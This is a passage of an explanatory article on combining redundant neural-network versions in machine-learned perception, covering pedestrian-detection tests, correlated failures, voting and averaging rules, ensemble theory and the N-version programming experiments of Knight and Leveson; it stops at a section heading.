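# Combining redundant solutions to one task in machine-learned perception

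## What it means to solve one task several ways

Machine-learned perception is software that turns sensor data, such as camera images, into a description of the surroundings, such as where there are pedestrians and parked vans. Instead of writing the rules by hand, engineers adjust the parameters of a neural network until its outputs fit a large set of labelled examples. The result is one complete solution to the task, or one version. Engineers can build several versions with different training data, network designs or sensors, and combine their outputs. The combination is usually more accurate than the individual versions, and where one version fails, another may still get the answer right. Redundancy means having more than one version that can do the task. It gives less protection the more often the versions fail on the same inputs.

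*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, describes tests in which three cars drove, one at a time, at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road at night. When the dummy wore black clothes with reflective strips on its limbs and joints, much like a road worker's gear, the Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 never slowed. The Subaru Forester stopped in time in every run but one, in which it slowed by more than 80%.

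Suppose that one car carried two of these systems and braked whenever either of them detected a pedestrian. If the two were the Honda's and the Subaru's, the Subaru's would have braked in nearly every case that the Honda's missed. If they were the Honda's and the Mazda's, the benefit would depend on the pedestrian's clothes. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025), the detailed study behind the announcement, reports that for a dummy in a reflective jacket, the Honda's system did not slow the car, while the Mazda's cut the speed by 53 to 62%. For a dummy in white under weak street lighting, the Honda's did far better than the Mazda's. Both systems missed the dummy in reflective strips at every level of lighting, so combining them would not have helped there.

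These tests covered whole braking systems, so the fault could lie in a camera, a network or the logic that decides when to brake. IIHS could not explain the misses. Kidd and Spivey suspect that the strips broke the human outline into separate pieces. The motoring association AAA tested four vehicles and found similarly varied results. According to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, the effect of high-visibility clothing at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

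### What a network outputs, and how it goes wrong

A detection network outputs a list of entries, each with a class such as "pedestrian", a box that marks the object's place in the image, and a confidence between 0 and 1. Out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.9, 90 should be correct, according to *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of safety methods for neural networks. Modern networks tend to be overconfident, so in practice fewer are. The designer picks a threshold and discards every entry below it. Lowering the threshold lets through more false alarms, which are reports of objects that are not there, while raising it causes the network to miss more objects that are there.

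Counting these errors takes a convention, since no box fits exactly. *Robustness Analysis of Pedestrian Detectors for Surveillance* (2018) uses a common one: divide the area that the reported box and the true box share by the area that they cover together, and accept a match if the ratio exceeds one half. A true box without a match is a missed detection, and a reported box without a match is a false alarm. (A badly placed box around a real pedestrian therefore counts as both.)

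Classifying a whole image is simpler, because the network picks one label and is either right or wrong. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, point out that most networks have no "don't know" output, so an image the network cannot recognise still gets a label like any other.

### More sensors, more tasks, or more solutions

Several methods add information to a perception system, but only some give it a second solution to the same task. Maram Akila discusses these methods together in a chapter of the survey by Houben and colleagues. Sensor fusion adds to the input. A second camera or a lidar (a laser range-finder) measures the same scene, and the system predicts from all the data together. Multi-task training adds to the output. One network learns, for example, to label every pixel by object type and also to estimate its distance, and each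 task can benefit from what the two have in common. By extension, Akila writes, solving the same task in several ways "can be beneficial for performance and provide a measure of redundancy". Akila doesn't quantify either benefit, and describes the information that all these methods collect as "non-independent". In plain ensembles, a voting rule combines the outputs of several networks into one, and computation grows in proportion to the number of networks.

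A multi-task network is not redundant in this sense, because an output for one task, such as a distance estimate, cannot replace an output for another, such as pedestrian detection. The tasks also usually share the early layers, with a separate output branch for each, so if the shared layers discard the information about a pedestrian, no branch can recover it. The branches can still be checked against each other, since sharp jumps in distance should fall on the boundaries between objects.

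Sensor fusion is harder to classify. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, list it next to ensembles as a redundancy strategy. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, describe six ways to process camera, lidar and radar data and count all of them as redundant except a single network on a single sensor. The redundant ones include one network that takes in data from all three sensors at once. For testing, however, they group this fusing network with the single-sensor one, because engineers can only test it directly, as a whole. The grouping used for testing seems the better guide. A fusing network has no parts that do the task alone, so nobody can measure how often one part succeeds where another fails, and it counts as one version with input from several sensors.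 A camera network and a lidar network that each find pedestrians are two versions. If each also runs on its own computer, they are two channels. The deliberate differences between them, in sensor, data, architecture or algorithm, are their diversity.

### Broken chips and learned mistakes

Safety engineers divide failures by their origin. EEMUA's *Random Hardware Failure* defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware. The rate at which a given type of chip breaks may still be predictable, as IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* notes, and this lets engineers calculate a hazard rate, the expected number of dangerous failures per hour of operation.

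A systematic failure has a fixed cause. The entry *systematic failure* (2015) in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, describes a failure that consistently occurs under particular conditions and that someone can reproduce by applying them again. An Electropedia entry from 2014 adds that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the operating procedures removes it. Replacing the part with a new one of the same design therefore does not remove the failure.

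Software does not wear out. *VEDLIoT* (2022) observes that the standards derived from IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, therefore assume that software has only systematic faults. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, is one of them. Neural networks fit this assumption with one complication, which *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) describes. A neuron's connection can change at random during operation, but this is an ordinary fault in whatever runs the network. The faults peculiar to machine learning are in the network's layout, the learning algorithm or the training set, and they exist before the network is first used. Sämann and colleagues call them "systematic and latent" weaknesses, which cause an error only when triggering data arrives.

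The reflective strips look like such a trigger. Kidd and Spivey expected failures to repeat, so they stopped testing a condition once a car had barely slowed in two consecutive runs. Failures also cluster in larger samples. *GateTrace* (2026) examines the pedestrian crossings that automatic trackers miss in video of dense crowds. One tracker, ByteTrack, recovered 206 of 210 crossings by clearly visible people but only 83 of 180 by people largely hidden behind others, so its overall miss rate would not describe either group.

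However, "similar conditions" is a looser term for a network than for a machine part. Doran and Reif took 11 images of the digit 8 that their network had misread and rotated each one through a full circle in one-degree steps. The network read each image correctly at some angle, and a turn of about 20 degrees was enough for 10 of the 11. So a network always repeats a learned mistake on the identical image, and often but not always on similar images.

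This difference in origin explains why duplication works for computers and not for networks. If one of two computers breaks, the other will probably keep working. If one of two copies of a network misreads an image, the other misreads it too, because it has the same parameters and performs the same arithmetic. Doran and Reif presented one image to a trained network 10,000 times and got the same result every time. They then skipped the experiment with two identical networks because they expected it to reveal only random hardware errors, such as a bit flipped by radiation. Comparing the outputs of two copies is still a sound way to check that the hardware calculated correctly, but it cannot show whether the network's answer is true.

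A classic example from conventional software is the first Ariane 5 rocket, which veered off course and exploded on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. It carried two units for measuring its attitude and motion, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) records that both stopped almost simultaneously, the standby unit first. An unprotected conversion of one variable had produced an error, and the specification required the processor to shut down after any error of this kind. The Board traced that rule to a habit in the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures, which a backup can handle. But the backup ran the same code on the same flight, so it hit the same error, and the rule shut down two healthy units.

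ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) calls this a common cause failure, in which two or more elements fail as a direct result of a single event or root cause. Other examples are fog in front of two cameras and a labelling error in a data set used to train two networks. The obvious remedy for copied mistakes is to build the second version differently, which software engineers tried decades ago under the name N-version programming. Versions built differently need not fail together, but they still can, so someone has to count how often they do.

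### Counting the failures that versions share

It may seem odd to speak of the probability of a systematic failure, given that a trained network either fails on a certain image or does not. The chance lies in which image arrives. Gottschalk and colleagues treat the input $x$ and its correct label $y$ as random draws from the conditions of use. Version $i$, which computes the output $h_i(x)$, fails when

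$$F_i = \{h_i(x) \neq y\}, \qquad p_i = P(F_i).$$

The probability $p_i$ is then the share of inputs on which the version is wrong, and it changes with the mix of inputs: the same network has one value in daylight and another at night. Joint failure is the event that all versions are wrong on the same input. For two versions its probability is $p_{12} = P(F_1 \cap F_2)$. Their failures are independent if

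$$p_{12} = p_1 \, p_2,$$

and with $n$ versions the probability of joint failure under independence is the product of all $n$ separate probabilities. To measure the departure from independence, give each version an indicator that equals 1 when it fails and 0 when it does not. The failure correlation is the Pearson correlation of the two indicators:

$$\rho = \frac{p_{12} - p_1 p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\,\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}}.$$

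If the versions fail independently, $\rho = 0$. If the second version is an exact copy of the first, $\rho = 1$, because then $p_{12} = p_1$ and the second version removes no failures. A negative value means the versions share fewer failures than independent ones would.

Doran and Reif's results allow a worked example. They tested a fully connected network and a convolutional one, the usual design for images, on 10,000 handwritten digits. Their percentages translate into these counts:

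| | Convolutional right | Convolutional wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected right | 9,823 | 17 | 9,840 |
| Fully connected wrong | 135 | 25 | 160 |
| Total | 9,958 | 42 | 10,000 |

The two networks' failure probabilities are 0.016 and 0.0042. If their failures were independent, both would be wrong on 10,000 × 0.016 × 0.0042 images, or about 0.7. Both were wrong on 25, about 37 times as many. Yet $\rho$ is only about 0.30, which many fields would consider a weak correlation. When failures are rare, the product $p_1 p_2$ is so small that even a modest correlation adds far more to the joint failure probability than the product itself.

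How well one version backs up another also depends on which of the two fails. The convolutional network was right on 135 of the 160 images (84%) that the fully connected network got wrong, while the fully connected network was right on 17 of the 42 (40%) that the convolutional network got wrong. The weaker network is a poor backup for the better one because it also gets most of those 42 images wrong.

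In 19 of the 25 joint failures, both networks gave the same wrong digit, and in the other 6 they gave different wrong digits. A system that compares the two answers would accept the 19 but detect the 6, and could then raise an alarm. ISO's vocabulary makes a related distinction for processors that run in lockstep, where the system compares their outputs cycle by cycle. A fault in them goes undetected only if both processors fail in exactly the same way.

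### Accuracy and protection

Another pair from the same experiments shows why one number cannot describe the value of a second version. Doran and Reif combined two convolutional networks that differed only in the numerical precision of their internal signals. Separately, the networks were wrong on 42 and 49 of the 10,000 digits. Adding their output scores and taking the highest total reduced the errors to 37, five fewer than the better network made, but a different test set might erase that gain. Both networks were wrong on 24 images, compared with about 0.2 expected if their errors were independent, and no rule that only chooses between their two answers can get those 24 right.

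A combination of redundant solutions can be judged by how much accuracy it gains, averaged over all inputs, and by how much protection it gives on inputs where one version has already failed. An engineer who wants to cite redundancy in a safety case needs to know how much protection it gives, which can't be determined from a gain in average accuracy. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

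## Combining the outputs and why accuracy improves

Under the simplest voting rule, majority vote, the system outputs the answer that more than half of the versions give. Suppose that three versions each misread 10% of images and that their failures are independent. The vote fails if exactly two versions are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028.$$

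The error falls from 10% to 2.8%. With five such versions, at least three have to be wrong, and the error falls to about 0.86%:

$$10 \times 0.1^3 \times 0.9^2 + 5 \times 0.1^4 \times 0.9 + 0.1^5 \approx 0.0086.$$

(If there are more than two possible labels, two wrong versions may give different wrong answers. The vote then has no majority, and the system needs a fallback, such as a warning or the answer of one preferred version.)

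*When are ensembles really effective?* (Theisen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If jurors decide independently and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right decision by majority vote. If that probability is below one half, a larger jury is less likely to do so. For example, if three independent versions each misread a group of difficult images 60% of the time, their majority vote would be wrong 64.8% of the time. A vote can therefore raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on the hardest inputs.

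Even when versions fail independently, their majority vote can be less accurate than the best version. If three such versions have error rates of 1%, 10% and 10%, the vote is wrong on 1.18% of inputs, because the two weak versions outvote the strong one whenever both fail.

### Averaging, weighting and selecting

Majority vote does not account for how confident each version is. The designer can instead add up the scores that the versions give to each label and take the label with the highest total. Suppose two versions give a speed-limit sign 0.55 for "30" and 0.45 for "80", while a third gives 0.05 and 0.95. The majority vote is "30", but the totals are 1.15 for "30" and 1.85 for "80". Adding scores improves the result if the third version has good reason to be confident, but lets it overrule two correct versions if it is overconfident. The designer can also multiply each version's vote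 or scores by a weight, so that better versions count for more.

Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, compared these rules on photographs of German traffic signs. They trained three networks of different designs on the same images, then used half of the 12,630 test images to set the weights and the other half for testing. Each network's weight was inversely proportional to its risk score. In that score, an error that could lead to a serious accident, such as reading a speed limit of 30 as 80, counted ten times as much as a minor one. The weights were 0.573 for EfficientNetB0, 0.301 for VGG16 and 0.126 for AlexNet.

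| Network or voting rule | Accuracy | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.17% | 45 |
| VGG16 | 97.37% | 20 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.13% | 17 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 |
| Sum of scores | 98.32% | 14 |
| Weighted sum of scores | 98.40% | 11 |

Majority vote did worse than EfficientNetB0 alone, perhaps partly because the system used the answer of AlexNet, the weakest network, whenever all three disagreed. The weighted sum beat EfficientNetB0 by 0.27 percentage points, or about 17 of the 6,315 test images, and cut severe errors from 17 to 11. When Gao and colleagues later split the same test images afresh, the gain in accuracy was similar (98.35% against 98.16%), but the weighted sum made 14 severe errors against EfficientNetB0's 16. The safety benefit therefore looks real but small, and its size is uncertain.

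They also asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to choose the weights. Its weights gave slightly higher accuracy than theirs in the first test, 98.50%, but led to 13 severe errors instead of 11.

Weights can also cancel the redundancy. With a weight of 0.573, EfficientNetB0 outvotes the other two networks combined, so a weighted vote on labels always returns its answer. In the second split, the weighted vote matched EfficientNetB0 on every measure. Adding weighted scores avoids this, because the other two networks can still change the result when EfficientNetB0's confidence is low.

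Fixed weights cannot adjust when a camera suddenly goes dark. The system then needs either weights that depend on the input, which a gating network can learn to supply, or a rule for selecting one version at a time. *Ensemble Bayesian Decision Making with Redundant Deep Perceptual Control Policies* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes such a selector for a one-fifth-scale self-driving car. Three networks each computed a steering command, one from the left camera, one from the right camera and one from satellite positioning. Each network processed its input many times, with randomly chosen connections switched off each time. Its uncertainty was the variation among its answers plus its own estimate of the noise, and the car followed the least uncertain network. The car crashed when it relied on a single network and the sensor data contained unfamiliar noise, but the ensemble kept it driving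 even after several sensors failed.

Lee and colleagues considered a weighted average of the steering commands and rejected it. If one network steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, the average command drives the car straight into it. Selecting one network's command avoids this problem but relies on the uncertainty estimate, so a network with a wrong command and low estimated uncertainty gets control of the car.

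The rule for combining outputs can matter more than the choice of networks. *Learning Ensembles of Vision-based Safety Control Filters* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2024) combined thirty networks that judged from a car's six cameras whether a planned action was safe. It built the networks from two pre-trained image models with three training methods, using simulated versions of real accidents. A majority vote recognised 77% of safe actions and 81% of unsafe ones. Averaging the same networks' outputs recognised 90% of safe actions but only 54% of unsafe ones. This is probably partly because networks with larger outputs dominate an average, whereas every network counts equally in a vote.

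Running thirty networks on every input takes a lot of computation, so Tabbara and Sibai also tried running the ensemble only when two small networks disagreed about whether an action was safe. When both small networks were reasonably good at recognising safe and unsafe actions, the ensemble ran on 22% of inputs, and the system recognised 78% of safe actions and 76% of unsafe ones. However, if the two small networks make the same mistake, the ensemble doesn't run and can't correct it.

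### Combining lists of detected objects

To combine several detectors, the system must first work out which of their boxes refer to the same object. Otherwise, averaging could turn correct boxes around two pedestrians into one box around the gap between them.

A common procedure pools the boxes from all versions and starts with the most confident one. From each other version, it adds the box of the same class that overlaps this one most, provided that their overlap ratio exceeds one half. It sets this group aside and repeats the process until no boxes remain. Each group is then one candidate object, with one vote for each version in the group. The system can use the position of the most confident box or average the coordinates of all boxes in the group.

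The overlap threshold affects the votes. If two boxes of equal size, each 30 pixels wide, are offset sideways by 10 pixels, they share exactly half of the area they cover together, so the match fails. Two versions that both found the same pedestrian are then counted as finding two objects, with one vote each. A lower threshold avoids this but merges people who stand close together.

After grouping the boxes, the system can accept an object if any version reports it, if most do, or only if all do. For example, three versions might examine the same patch of road, each with a 10% chance of missing a pedestrian who is there and a 10% chance of reporting one who is not, with all errors independent.

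| Rule | Missed detections | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One version alone | 10% | 10% |
| Any version | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Most versions | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All versions | 27.1% | 0.1% |

With the "any version" rule, the system misses a pedestrian only if all three versions do, which has probability $0.1^3$. It avoids a false alarm only if all three versions correctly report nothing, so a false alarm has probability $1 - 0.9^3$. The "all versions" rule swaps the two probabilities.

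Most patches of road are empty, so there are many chances for a false alarm. If 100 of 10,000 patches contain a pedestrian, the "any version" rule reduces expected misses from 10 to 0.1 but raises expected false alarms from 990 to about 2,683. Needless braking is also dangerous, because the driver behind may not stop in time.

An engineer can also reduce misses in a single version by lowering its confidence threshold. To judge whether the extra versions are worth having, the engineer should therefore set the thresholds so that both designs raise the same number of false alarms, then compare their misses.

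The trade-off can be worse than the table shows if the versions' errors are dependent. If fog makes all three versions miss the same pedestrians, but their false alarms have different causes, the "any version" rule removes few misses and still passes on nearly all the false alarms.

### Why averaging reduces the error

For numerical outputs, such as distances, there is an exact formula for what averaging gains. Let $q_1, \dots, q_m$ be the predictions of $m$ versions, $\bar q$ their average and $y$ the true value. Each version's error is its distance from the average plus the average's own error:

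$$q_i - y = (q_i - \bar q) + (\bar q - y).$$

Square both sides and average over the versions. The cross term is $2(\bar q - y)$ times the average of $q_i - \bar q$, which is zero by the definition of $\bar q$. What remains, after rearranging, is

$$(\bar q - y)^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m (q_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m (q_i - \bar q)^2.$$

The ensemble's squared error equals the average squared error of the versions minus the spread of their predictions around the ensemble's prediction. Krogh and Vedelsby published this result, called the ambiguity decomposition, in 1994.

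Suppose a pedestrian is 9 metres away and two versions predict 8 and 12 metres. Their squared errors are 1 and 9, which average to 5. The ensemble predicts 10, and each version is 2 metres from that, so the spread is 4. The ensemble's squared error is 5 − 4 = 1.

The spread is never negative, so the ensemble's error is never larger than the average error of the versions. It can be larger than the best version's error. Here the ensemble only ties with the version that predicted 8 metres. If the pedestrian were 8 metres away, that version would be right and the ensemble would be off by 2 metres.

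More spread also does not by itself make the ensemble more accurate. If the two versions had predicted 6 and 14, the spread would rise from 4 to 16, but the average squared error would rise from 5 to 17, and the ensemble would still predict 10.

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extended the result from one prediction to the expected error over many possible training runs:

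$$\text{expected error} = \text{noise} + \text{average bias} + \text{average variance} - \text{diversity}.$$

Noise is the randomness in the correct answers, which no model can predict. Bias is the error of a version's central prediction across all its possible training runs, and variance measures how far a single run's prediction is from that centre. "Diversity" here means the expected spread of the outputs, not deliberate differences in how engineers build the versions. Wood and colleagues conclude that engineers should balance bias, variance and diversity rather than simply maximise diversity.

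In the simplest case, the versions come from independent training runs of the same kind, each with variance $V$. With squared error, the expected spread is then $(1 - 1/m)V$, and the ensemble's expected error is noise plus bias plus $V/m$. Ten versions remove 90% of the variance, but no number of versions reduces the bias. If all versions learn from one data set, errors that the data set causes in every run, such as those from a systematic labelling mistake, also remain.

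One experiment with handwritten digits compared an ensemble of small networks, each with 20 internal units, with an ensemble of networks with 100 units each. The small networks differed more from one another in their outputs, but the ensemble of larger networks had the lower error because its members had less bias and less variance.

The decomposition holds only if the combining rule matches the measure of error. For squared error, the matching rule is the ordinary average. Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability for the correct label. For cross-entropy, the matching rule is to multiply the $m$ versions' probabilities for each label, take the $m$-th root, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

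Wood and colleagues prove that when answers are simply right or wrong, the gain over the average version can't be calculated from the versions' disagreement alone, whatever the combining rule. It also depends on which label is correct. For example, when three versions split two to one, the amount of disagreement is the same whether the majority is right or wrong. If the majority is right, the average error on that input is one third and a majority vote reduces it to zero. If the majority is wrong, the average error is two thirds and the vote raises it to one.

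### How much a vote can gain

Theisen and colleagues found a way to bound the gain from a vote nonetheless. They define the ensemble improvement rate (EIR) as the fraction of the average error that the vote removes, and the disagreement-error ratio (DER) as the rate at which two randomly drawn versions disagree, divided by the average error:

$$\text{EIR} = \frac{\text{average error} - \text{error of the vote}}{\text{average error}}, \qquad \text{DER} = \frac{\text{average disagreement}}{\text{average error}}.$$

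Without further assumptions, a majority vote can have up to twice the average error rate of the individual versions. For instance, suppose that exactly two of three versions are wrong on 30% of inputs, and all three are right on the rest. If the errors are spread evenly across the versions, each is wrong on 20% of inputs, but the vote is wrong on 30%.

To exclude such cases, Theisen and colleagues introduce a condition called competence. Let $W$ be the fraction of versions that are wrong on a random input. For every $t$ between 0 and one half, competence requires

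$$P(t \le W < \tfrac12) \;\ge\; P(\tfrac12 \le W \le 1-t).$$

Roughly, inputs on which a minority of versions is wrong have to be at least as common as the mirror-image inputs on which a majority is. The condition held in all the ensembles they checked. It guarantees that the vote is no worse than the average version, and with $K$ possible labels it gives

$$\text{DER} \;\ge\; \text{EIR} \;\ge\; \frac{2(K-1)}{K}\,\text{DER} - \frac{3K-4}{K}.$$

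A vote can correct a version only where other versions disagree with it, so low disagreement limits the gain. For two labels, the lower bound is DER − 1.

The three independent versions with 10% error can be used to check the bounds. With two labels, two different versions disagree on 18% of inputs. The average disagreement is 12%, because the two versions are drawn with replacement and a third of the draws pair a version with itself. The DER is therefore 1.2, so the EIR must lie between 0.2 and 1.2. The error falls from 10% to 2.8%, which gives an EIR of 0.72. The bounds are loose, but the DER and EIR had a linear correlation of at least 0.96 in six of the eight settings that Theisen and colleagues plotted.

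The experiments also showed where to expect small gains. Networks large enough to fit every training example exactly tended to disagree less, relative to their errors, than networks that could not. All the image-classifying ensembles with a DER below 1 consisted of networks large enough to do this. Twenty-five copies of the language model BERT, adapted to seven small data sets, also had DERs below 1 and gained little from being combined. Random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, kept a high improvement rate even when each tree fitted its training data exactly. Much of the older enthusiasm for ensembles came from work on trees, so it may not apply to today's large networks.

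Gains on images can be modest. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) reports an experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with every picture shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Single networks labelled 55% of the pictures correctly, and averaging their outputs raised this to 59%. That removes about 9% of the errors, compared with 72% in the idealised example.

The EIR compares a vote with the average version, so it can also make an ensemble of unequal networks look better than it is. The majority vote in the first traffic-sign test removed 38% of the average error but did worse than EfficientNetB0.

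### One larger network instead

An engineer with enough computing power to run four networks could run one larger network instead. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two options on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Four ResNet-18 networks combined and one wider network both had a Brier score of 0.084. This score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. On a newly collected set of photographs, both scored 0.210.

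The ensemble and the wider network helped with largely the same images. Abe and colleagues measured how much each improved on a single ResNet-18 for every image. The correlation between the two improvements was 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one, about as high as one would expect between two equally good ensembles.

An ensemble of four randomly chosen networks, similar in accuracy but different in design, did no better on unfamiliar images than would be expected of a single network with the same accuracy on familiar images. This is evidence against the idea that different architectures by themselves make a system robust to new conditions.

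*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) studies random-feature models, which are simplified networks in which only the last layer learns. It proves that if each model has more features than there are training examples, the average of infinitely many models makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. This assumes no regularisation (a penalty on large parameters), but the predictions remain close if the penalty is small. Finite ensembles also come close to a single model with the same total number of features. Small neural networks showed a similar pattern in the paper's experiments.

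Evidence from language models, however, suggests that an ensemble can outperform a single network of any size when the training data is fixed. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) and extrapolated their prediction loss. A single network's loss would level off at 3.43, however large the network became. An ensemble of many networks with 300 million parameters each would level off at 3.34, and three such networks were enough to get below 3.43. Tuning the training settings for the ensemble as a whole lowered its estimated limit to 3.27.

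Kim and colleagues cite an explanation by Allen-Zhu and Li. When the data contain several features that are each sufficient for most examples, a single network tends to learn only one, while independently trained networks learn different ones. Random-feature models cannot show this effect because their features never change during training. This may be why the theorem and the language-model results support different conclusions.

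A single 300-million-parameter network trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's gain. So a system without redundancy can keep most of the accuracy that an ensemble adds.

Whether an ensemble beats a single larger network seems to depend on scale and on the limits the experimenter sets. *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (2020) found that splitting one network into several independent ones improves performance once the memory budget is large enough. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) likewise found that ensembles become more competitive with a single larger model as the total number of parameters grows. In the simulations of *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), ensembles beat single networks at large computing budgets when the single network's width was tightly limited. When the limit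 was 16 times higher, the widest single network beat ensembles of up to 32 narrower ones.

For driving, ensembles seem to work better than larger single networks in Tabbara and Sibai's experiments. Their deeper single networks, with about eight times as many parameters as an ensemble member, recognised 51 to 57% of unsafe actions, against 81% for the best mixed ensemble. The larger networks recognised more of the safe actions, but the average of their two rates was about 70%, compared with 79% for the ensemble. However, many of the small members also had a better average than the larger networks, which Tabbara and Sibai think had overfitted their limited training data. A larger network that performs worse than a small one is a weak baseline, so this result does not refute Abe and colleagues, who compared ensembles with well-chosen single networks. In towns absent from the training data, the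 ensembles still improved on their members, though by less.

Ensembles that take less compute to build tend to lose part of the accuracy gain. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) reports that networks adapted from the same pre-trained model are often too similar for combining them to help much. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues similarly found that language models disagreed less the longer they shared their training before separating. BatchEnsemble, which imitates several networks inside one by slightly modifying shared parameters, performed almost exactly like a single network in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026).

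An engineer who only wants accuracy should therefore train both an ensemble and a larger network within the same budget and compare them. Abe and colleagues concede that it is not always easy to train a single network that matches an ensemble, and they still regard ensembles as a reliable way to improve performance. But a larger network is still one version, so if it misses a pedestrian, nothing else in the system can report that pedestrian. A wider camera network also can't use distances that only a lidar measured.

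### Equal gains, unequal joint failures

An accuracy gain does not show that joint failures are rare, because joint failures drop out of the calculation. Take three versions, and let $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ be the probabilities that exactly one, exactly two and all three are wrong. The average error is $(a_1 + 2a_2 + 3a_3)/3$. The vote fails with probability $a_2 + a_3$, if a missing majority counts as a failure. The gain is the difference:

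$$\frac{a_1 + 2a_2 + 3a_3}{3} - (a_2 + a_3) = \frac{a_1 - a_2}{3}.$$

The probability of joint failure, $a_3$, has cancelled. Inputs on which every version fails add the same amount to the average error and to the error of the vote, so they have no effect on the improvement. Two ensembles can therefore have the same error rates before and after voting and still differ greatly in how often all their versions fail:

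| | Independent failures | Clustered failures |
|---|---|---|
| Each version wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Exactly one wrong | 24.3% | 21.6% |
| Exactly two wrong | 2.7% | 0% |
| All three wrong | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| Majority vote wrong | 2.8% | 2.8% |

An engineer cannot distinguish these ensembles by accuracy alone. Suppose the failures are missed pedestrians, and the engineer switches to the "any version" rule expecting a miss rate of 0.1%. The second ensemble's miss rate will be 2.8%.

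The same holds for averages of numbers. If two versions both predict 12 metres for a pedestrian who is 9 metres away, averaging leaves the 3-metre error unchanged, and the zero spread between the predictions doesn't reveal it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the error that remains after averaging the "invisible" part of a model's uncertainty, because disagreement between the versions cannot reveal an error they share.

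## Why separately built versions fail on the same inputs

In the 1970s, software engineers proposed N-version programming as a simple way to get versions that make different errors. Several teams write the same program from the same specification without talking to one another, and the system runs all N programs on every input and compares their outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions two early uses. The Airbus A310 had two programs for its slats and flaps, which disconnected if their outputs differed too much. On Swedish railways, signals turned red when two programs disagreed.

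Engineers who calculated the benefit usually assumed that the versions' failures were independent. If so, two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand would fail together on one in a million. John Knight and Nancy Leveson suspected that programmers working separately still make the same mistakes, and they ran an experiment to test this.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs in Pascal. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because using the same set for all of them could have filtered out mistakes that several programs shared.

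Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs. They compared each program's 241 results for every input with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests. Any discrepancy or crash counted as a failure. The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%.

To test for independence, let $p_i$ be the failure probability of program $i$. The probabilities that no program fails on an input, that exactly one does, and that two or more do are

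$$P_0 = \prod_i (1-p_i), \qquad P_1 = \sum_i \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\,P_0, \qquad P_{\text{more}} = 1 - P_0 - P_1.$$

With the failure counts from the experiment, independence predicts that two or more programs fail together on about 127 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255. With $n$ inputs and $K$ coincident failures, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{K - nP_{\text{more}}}{\sqrt{nP_{\text{more}}(1-P_{\text{more}})}} \approx 100.5,$$

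whereas a value above 2.33 is enough to reject independence at the 99% level. The discrepancy is even larger for bigger groups. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, where independence predicts fewer than one, and on two inputs eight programs failed.

Individual pairs could fail together far more often than the average suggests. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3. The Californian program was right on 99.9% of all inputs but would have been useless as a backup for the Virginian one.

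Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found that some programmers had made the same mistake. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked only one of these cases. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed on every input where the second did. They also found apparently different mistakes that caused failures on the same inputs. Some inputs are special cases that are hard to handle in several parts of a solution, so programmers can make different mistakes on them.

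### The dispute over the result

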